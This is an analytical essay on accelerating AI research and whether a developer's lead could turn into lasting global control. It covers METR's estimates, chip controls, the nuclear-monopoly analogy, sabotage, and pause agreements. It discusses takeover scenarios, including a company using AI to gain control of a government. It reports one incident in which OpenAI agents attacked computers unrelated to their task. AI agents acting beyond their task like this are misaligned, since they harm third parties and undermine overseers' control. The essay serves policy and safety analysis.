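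Infobae cautions that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

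Released models show less of a change. In August, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up, according to IFP. The blogger thezvi thinks the acceleration is real, but accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

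AI progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. Progress on Epoch AI's index had already sped up in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

The most serious limitation is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so and to publish its overall conclusions, but outsiders have to trust its judgement on much of the rest.

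Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If these estimates are accurate, the doubling would pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold as long as the newer model scored no more than five points higher. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

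Records of code show the same difference. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a staff note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa calculates that researchers' individual productivity had probably more than doubled, unless much of the new code was wordy or barely useful. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Anthropic estimated that spring that its research as a whole had sped up by well under a factor of two.

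These figures are compatible if people spend much of their time on work that AI speeds up less. If coding takes half of a project's time and nothing else gets faster, even instant coding can only double the pace. That is some evidence for bottlenecks, but METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or compute would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

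### A lead in months and a lead in capability

Faster progress can leave a lead in months unchanged while making the same lead much larger in capability. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, a lag of m months corresponds to a gap of

G^(m/12)

At the 14-fold annual growth assumed so far, a six-month lag is a 3.7-fold gap in effective compute. If three years of progress happened in one, effective compute would grow about 2,700-fold (14³) each year, and a six-month lag would be a 52-fold gap.

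| Speed of progress | Gap after a six-month lag | Lag from a 16-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 14-fold a year | 3.7-fold | 12.6 months |
| Twice as fast | 14-fold | 6.3 months |
| Three times as fast | 52-fold | 4.2 months |

Either the lag in months or the ratio may stay the same, depending on what separates the two developers. If they share their methods and differ only in chips, the ratio stays at 16 and the lag shrinks as progress accelerates. If the follower repeats each of the leader's steps six months later, the lag stays at six months and the ratio grows. A shorter lag therefore doesn't necessarily mean a follower is catching up.

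Under the scaling law with an exponent of 0.155, a 52-fold gap leaves the leader with 46 per cent less reducible error than the follower, compared with 18 per cent less for a 3.7-fold gap, so it does not make the leader's model 52 times as useful. Frontier scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have recently risen by about 15 points a year, so a six-month lag amounts to about 7.5 points. If progress were twice as fast, a follower still six months behind would trail by about 15 points, as much as the frontier now gains in a year.

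### Whether followers speed up too

Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader's newest model becomes good enough to help with research, which doubles the speed of the leader's progress. The follower reaches that model's level six months later. If its progress then doubles in speed too, it stays six months behind. The gap in effective compute grows from 3.7-fold to 14-fold during the first six months and then stops growing.

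If the follower never speeds up, the gap reaches 52-fold after a year. At its old pace, the follower would then need 18 months to reach the position the leader held at that point, and that wait would grow by a year every year. But the leader's faster research, like extra spending, does not keep the follower from reaching the leader's original position in six months.

Close competitors seem to speed up at about the same time. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from the spring of 2026, estimated that research engineering had sped up about 1.6-fold at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Neither figure measures how much faster OpenAI's models improved, but OpenAI evidently has its own feedback loop.

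A follower with far fewer chips can download an open-weight model or pay for access to a closed one, and use it for research, but it can't run as many copies as the leader. Even with an equally good model, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would get only a tenth of the AI labour. It must also divide its chips between those copies, experiments and customers. Chip controls could therefore come to slow a rival's research as well as its training runs. Estimates based on training compute would then understate the controls' effect.

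Secrecy widens the difference further. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration include three it had not released, which finished training between July and October 2026. Rivals could not use these models for their own research or train on their answers. Withholding a model for two months gives the leader a 1.6-fold gain in effective compute at the usual speed of progress, 2.4-fold at twice that speed and 3.7-fold at three times. IFP warns that automated research could create a growing gap between what a company uses internally and what is available to everyone else.

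Anthropic also tries to keep its rivals from learning how it achieved the speed-up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a road map for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This suggests the company thinks its advantage depends partly on knowledge that others could copy, not only on its chips.

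Outsiders may also learn of an acceleration late. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the company's acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR thinks it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research in July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic did publish signs of the speed-up before METR's report appeared. According to thezvi, it reported a speed-up of 1.5-fold or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7-fold in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. A rival that read these documents would have known of much of the acceleration some weeks earlier, but not its cause.

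Secrecy is still unlikely to keep the speed-up from others entirely. Most of the speed-up comes from models that assist human researchers. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Any developer with a capable coding model can use it to assist its researchers without knowing Anthropic's methods. Secrecy would matter more if the leader's unreleased models began to make major discoveries by themselves, because a follower with only older models could not reproduce that research just by giving its staff better tools.

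## Whether a temporary lead can become lasting control

Secrecy and faster research can lengthen a lead, but rivals still reach each capability eventually unless the leader uses the extra time to stop them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers when a leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an advantage great enough to achieve complete world domination. Whether a leader has one depends on what everyone else has. The forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

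A leader that only wanted to keep others from building advanced AI could manage with less. It would need lasting control over the chips, factories or data centres that its rivals depend on. The argument that a lead could provide this control has four premises:

1. The lead lasts long enough for the leader to use it.
2. It gives the leader power that rivals cannot match.
3. The leader can find rival projects.
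4. The leader is willing to stop them.

### Whether the lead lasts

Bostrom took seriously the possibility that one project would get far ahead of the others within days or weeks. Others expect a "soft takeoff", in which AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did but 10 to 100 times faster, with many companies and countries taking part. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that a soft takeoff can still lead to a decisive strategic advantage.

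He reasoned that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and a company that kept its discoveries secret might hold one for several years. By this measure, progress would have to be 15 times as fast for a 24-month lead to equal a 30-year one, and about 51 times as fast for a seven-month lead to do so.

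Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdrew a central part of his original argument because he had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret discoveries and the follower makes 50 a year, which puts the follower two years behind. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the follower needs only 2.4 months to make 100 discoveries, and the leader would need 1,000 secret discoveries to stay two years ahead.

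A leader that made all its own discoveries would build up that larger stock as its research sped up, while its lead in time stayed the same. But if 90 per cent of its new ideas came from public research, its rivals would get most of the same boost and its lead in time would shrink. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the world's strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably have a large enough lead. For comparison, OpenAI used 11 per cent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, more than any other developer.

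One reader replied that leaks and spying depend on people, so they may not speed up as much as AI research does. A leader could then keep more discoveries secret at any one time. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough.

In Sytsma's RAND model of two competing economies, early leads fade when technology spreads quickly. They compound when wider use of AI produces data that improves it, or when profits pay for hardware the follower cannot afford. Neither mechanism requires AI to speed up AI research. Because the model assumes that AI can completely replace human workers and that developers can deploy it reliably, it is better evidence that lasting dominance is possible than that it is likely.

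### Whether the lead gives enough power

A better model does not automatically give its owner control over anything else. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, the researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a project with a billion-dollar budget would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output even if it became 10,000 times as productive. Today's leaders have much larger budgets. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would need only about a 250-fold increase in productivity to match that project's output.

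Another participant objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world if it can dominate a small but important part of it, such as the armed forces. The chip industry is another such part, because few companies make the most advanced chipmaking machines, processors and memory. But a leader would have to take control of those companies or persuade their governments to obey it, and having a better AI model would not obviously make that easy.

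Power also depends on how widely a country uses its AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of staying one or two years behind in models while putting AI into robots, drones and weapons faster. If the better American model mostly answered questions in a data centre, China could still end up more powerful.

A company's own government is another obstacle to lasting control. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize anyone else's. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that states have always absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on force, and expects them to do the same with AI. Kokotajlo answers that a company could use AI to help it gain control of a government through lobbying and political campaigns, instead of fighting it. In that kind of takeover,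 a lead over other AI developers might matter less than influence over officials.

### Seven months and 24 months

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale asks what materials any proposed route to such an advantage needs, how long it takes and how others could counter it. The leader can gain lasting control only if the route takes less time than the rival needs to catch up.

Suppose an American developer, working with its government, builds a model that would give them decisive power if they could put it to full use. They take two months to test the model and agree on a plan, then three months to cut a rival state off from all new chips. Three months is also roughly what overseas data centres had to comply with the American rental rule of November 2026. From then on, the rival's effective compute grows only through better methods. It reaches the leader's starting capability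 after

e + (m − e) · ln(G) / ln(g_a)

months, where m is the original lead, e is the five months before the cut-off takes effect, G is the yearly growth of the rival's effective compute before the cut-off, and g_a is the yearly gain from methods. With methods improving 2.8-fold a year, G is 14. With methods improving tenfold, G is 50.

| Original lead | Rival catches up if methods improve 2.8-fold a year | Rival catches up if methods improve tenfold a year |
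|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Month 10 | Month 8 |
| 24 months | Month 54 | Month 37 |

A seven-month lead, about the average American lead over China since 2023, leaves too little time for large construction projects. Huawei took 20 months to go from clearing the land at Horinger to opening the first AI building there. TSMC's first Arizona chip factory took about three and a half years to go from the start of construction to volume production. By month 10 the leader could have trained better models and broken into some of the rival's computers, but the leader would still depend mostly on the factories and weapons it already had.

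With a lead of 24 months, the longest that Anthropic hopes for, the leader could complete at least one round of large construction projects and, if methods improved slowly, perhaps a new chip factory as well. This lead helps much more than the shorter one because the cut-off begins while the rival still has 19 months of progress to make, rather than two.

Both scenarios are generous to the leader. They assume the rival gets no new chips, but the United States cannot stop Huawei's production by refusing licences and would have to disable the factories. The rival may also be able to resist without an equally good model, for instance by threatening to use nuclear weapons.

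AI could change the result by speeding up physical work. If builders finished in a quarter of the usual time, a site like Horinger would take five months, and even a seven-month lead would be long enough to build one. A short lead could therefore be decisive only if AI made construction and manufacturing much faster, as well as research.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, 49 months before the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. That lead was twice as long as the one Anthropic wants, and it was in the most powerful weapon built up to that time, but the United States did not use it to stop the Soviet programme.

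Participants in Grace's discussion disagreed about whether the United States could have turned its early nuclear lead into lasting control. One suggested that it could have attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs and built more while the Soviet Union was still in disarray. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities might only have led Stalin to invade the rest of Europe.

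The size of the American arsenal supports the second view, at least for the early years. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the United States had nine bombs in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948, none of them assembled. It could build bombs from 1945 but needed years to produce a large arsenal, and by then its monopoly was nearly over.

American leaders were also unwilling to start another war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and others wanted to threaten the Soviet Union if it refused international control of atomic energy. The American government proposed such control in 1946 and the Soviet Union refused, but the United States did not attack. Bostrom suggests that a human government may hold back because it fears the worst outcome more than it values a chance of dominance. One participant in the discussion said the United States would probably have declined a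 gamble with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed.

The United States also did not know how much time it had. In July 1949, its intelligence services still thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the following month. American aircraft detected the radioactive debris within days, which was clear evidence of the test but came too late to prevent the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

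A rival's work on advanced AI could be hard to detect. Satellites can find a large data centre, but The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that a data centre training an AI's successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. A leader might learn more by breaking into the rival's computers, if the leader's AI were good enough at hacking.

The comparison also fails in ways that could help an AI leader. An AI model can help build its successor, which an atomic bomb cannot do, so the leader's advantage could grow while the leader hesitated. A government might also be more willing to use AI, because it could coerce rivals without killing millions of people. However, China now has hundreds of nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had none in 1945. Unless AI let the leader find and destroy those weapons or intercept them reliably, China could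 respond to an attempt to disarm it by destroying the leader's cities.

### How rivals could respond

A rival that expects to be dominated has a strong reason to act early. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower gained much more by intervening while the gap was small than by waiting until it had grown. The follower could often delay or prevent a lead built on wider use and reinvestment, but had little success against one driven by AI accelerating its own research.

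The most direct response is to spend more. Closing the gap in capital spending between China's largest technology companies and the American hyperscalers would cost the Chinese government roughly 3 per cent of the country's yearly output. That is an enormous sum, but a state that thought its independence was at stake could spend it. But chip shortages would limit what the money could buy.

China could get more from the chips it already has by pooling them in one project. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. If pooling closed that gap, the Chinese project would gain nearly six months, assuming effective compute grows 14-fold a year. American developers could pool their chips too, but competition law and commercial rivalry would make that harder without government help.

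Countries other than the United States and China could form a joint project. They received about 18 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022, almost twice China's share. American companies own much of that compute, so the members might have to seize data centres or persuade the owners to cooperate. They would also have to agree on who would control the resulting model, and each additional government would bring more people who could leak the project's secrets.

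Rivals could also withhold something the leader needs. In April 2025 China began requiring licences for exports of several rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them, and Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week in May. The United States also depends on other countries, mostly allies, for chipmaking machines, processors and memory. If those allies came to fear American domination, they could restrict supplies, though their companies would lose their best customers. Such restrictions also encourage the leader to find other suppliers, so they are most useful before it has time to do so.

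In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states would use sabotage to stop a rival from gaining dominance through AI, starting with spies and cyberattacks, and that this could escalate to bombing data centres. They think the threat already discourages bids for dominance because every major power can make it. They recommend building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

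The threat of sabotage is a weaker deterrent than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A nuclear power can wait for an attack and then retaliate, but sabotage works only if it comes before the leader succeeds. A government would have to judge from incomplete evidence when the leader was getting too close, and a false alarm could start a war. A leader with nuclear weapons might also doubt that anyone would bomb its territory.

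Sabotage might not cause much delay, either. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, destroying half of a leader's chips sets it back by about three months, and destroying a tenth sets it back by about two weeks. The Stuxnet computer worm is thought to have broken around 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Repeated attacks would cause longer delays, as would corrupting a training run without the developer noticing. But the same arithmetic applies when a leader sabotages its followers, which makes it harder to turn a seven-month lead into a permanent one.

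### Using the lead to slow down

A leader could instead use its lead to develop AI more carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that as AI does more of the work of building its successors, they could advance faster than developers' ability to understand and control them. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task. He wants developers to admit permanent outside evaluators, companies in democracies to agree to limit the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

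Amodei thinks democracies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China. He therefore also favours tighter chip controls, better protection against theft and measures against distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement but rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

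He hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research. That is longer than the measured American lead, so by his own reasoning the United States could gain that much time only by widening its lead, persuading China to slow down too, or relying on China to progress more slowly once it had less to copy.

Opponents of a slowdown don't want to give up even a few months. Donald Trump believes that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that every month counts, as 80,000 Hours reports.

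The New Indian Express makes a different criticism, that Amodei's plan asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The newspaper cites a model of a two-country race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which one possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. Greater fear of a catastrophe makes the follower stop sprinting, but having fewer chips does not. On this view, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing could matter more than another round of export controls.

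ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down on its own with less risk to its lead than many people think. Giving up half its compute would set a developer back by only about three months, and Chinese developers would have less to learn from. ChinaTalk expects limits on compute or automated research to use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. Limits that grew stricter every year would use up more of the lead than a single cut.

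Parrack reaches a similar conclusion, starting from a nine-to-one American compute advantage. He estimates that 3.5 times as much compute lets one developer do research about 1.9 times as fast as another with an equally good model. A leader could therefore slow down and still keep pace with its rival, or use some of its chips to run more AI workers. He adds that careful development might take no longer, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. His argument is weaker if China pools its chips or the export controls fail.

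Even a safe lead might not persuade American officials to slow down. Qian argues that they keep finding new reasons to fear China, such as its electricity supply, which is about twice as large as America's. Qian doubts that the extra power would let China overtake the United States during a slowdown.

### How long a leader could stand still

A follower that learns from the leader slows down as it catches up, because it has less left to learn. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses this to calculate how long a leader could stop before losing its lead. If a follower's own research closes a fixed amount a of the capability gap each month and learning from the leader closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap remains, it catches a leader that has stopped after

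T = ln(1 + δ·G₀/a) / δ

months, where G₀ is the gap at the start of the pause. A follower six months behind that did all its own research would catch up in six months. If about 80 per cent of its progress came from learning, it would need 12.

Gan's full model covers the 18 months from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. In the model, compute doubles every six months and AI speeds up research. Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and uses them to infer how much the follower learns, so the 12-month catch-up time is an assumption rather than a finding.

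That assumption makes the follower's own research very slow, at 13 per cent of the leader's speed with the same model. Research speed in Gan's equations rises with the square root of compute, so 13 per cent implies that the follower has about one fifty-eighth of the leader's compute, if both countries are equally good at research and devote the same share of their chips to it. A more realistic figure of one fourteenth would give the follower about 27 per cent of the leader's speed. It would then catch up in 9.1 months, slightly longer than its original lag.

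The way a leader slows down also matters. Gan assumes that an unrestrained race between both countries has an 80 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophic failure or loss of control. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with continued safety research, cuts this to 29 per cent. A ceiling on the leader's monthly risk instead raises it to 97 per cent, because the ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when the follower, whose AI is very capable but less safe, can catch up. These figures also assume that the danger ends in both countries once either reaches the final level. If it doesn't, even a joint 24-month pause leaves a 79 per cent risk, rather than 7 per cent.

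A joint pause could last longer, but Gan finds that it becomes harder to maintain over time. Both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, so a follower that secretly resumed research would catch up faster the longer the pause had lasted. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The other country would then have less time to notice and respond, so monitoring would need to be more intensive and expensive.

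In Gan's main example, the agreement lasts 18.9 months, after which monitoring costs the two countries more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the follower does research at 27 per cent of the leader's speed, the agreement lasts only eight months. Gan had no evidence to guide the choice of how much countries value survival and control, so these durations are not forecasts. They suggest, however, that the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed would need cheaper monitoring or limits on new chips.

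The example also assumes that a country loses something decisive as soon as its rival passes its paused model. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes the leader, but the leader resumes on schedule and still reaches the final level first. Cheating would then benefit the follower only if it could turn its temporary lead into lasting power before the leader regained the lead.
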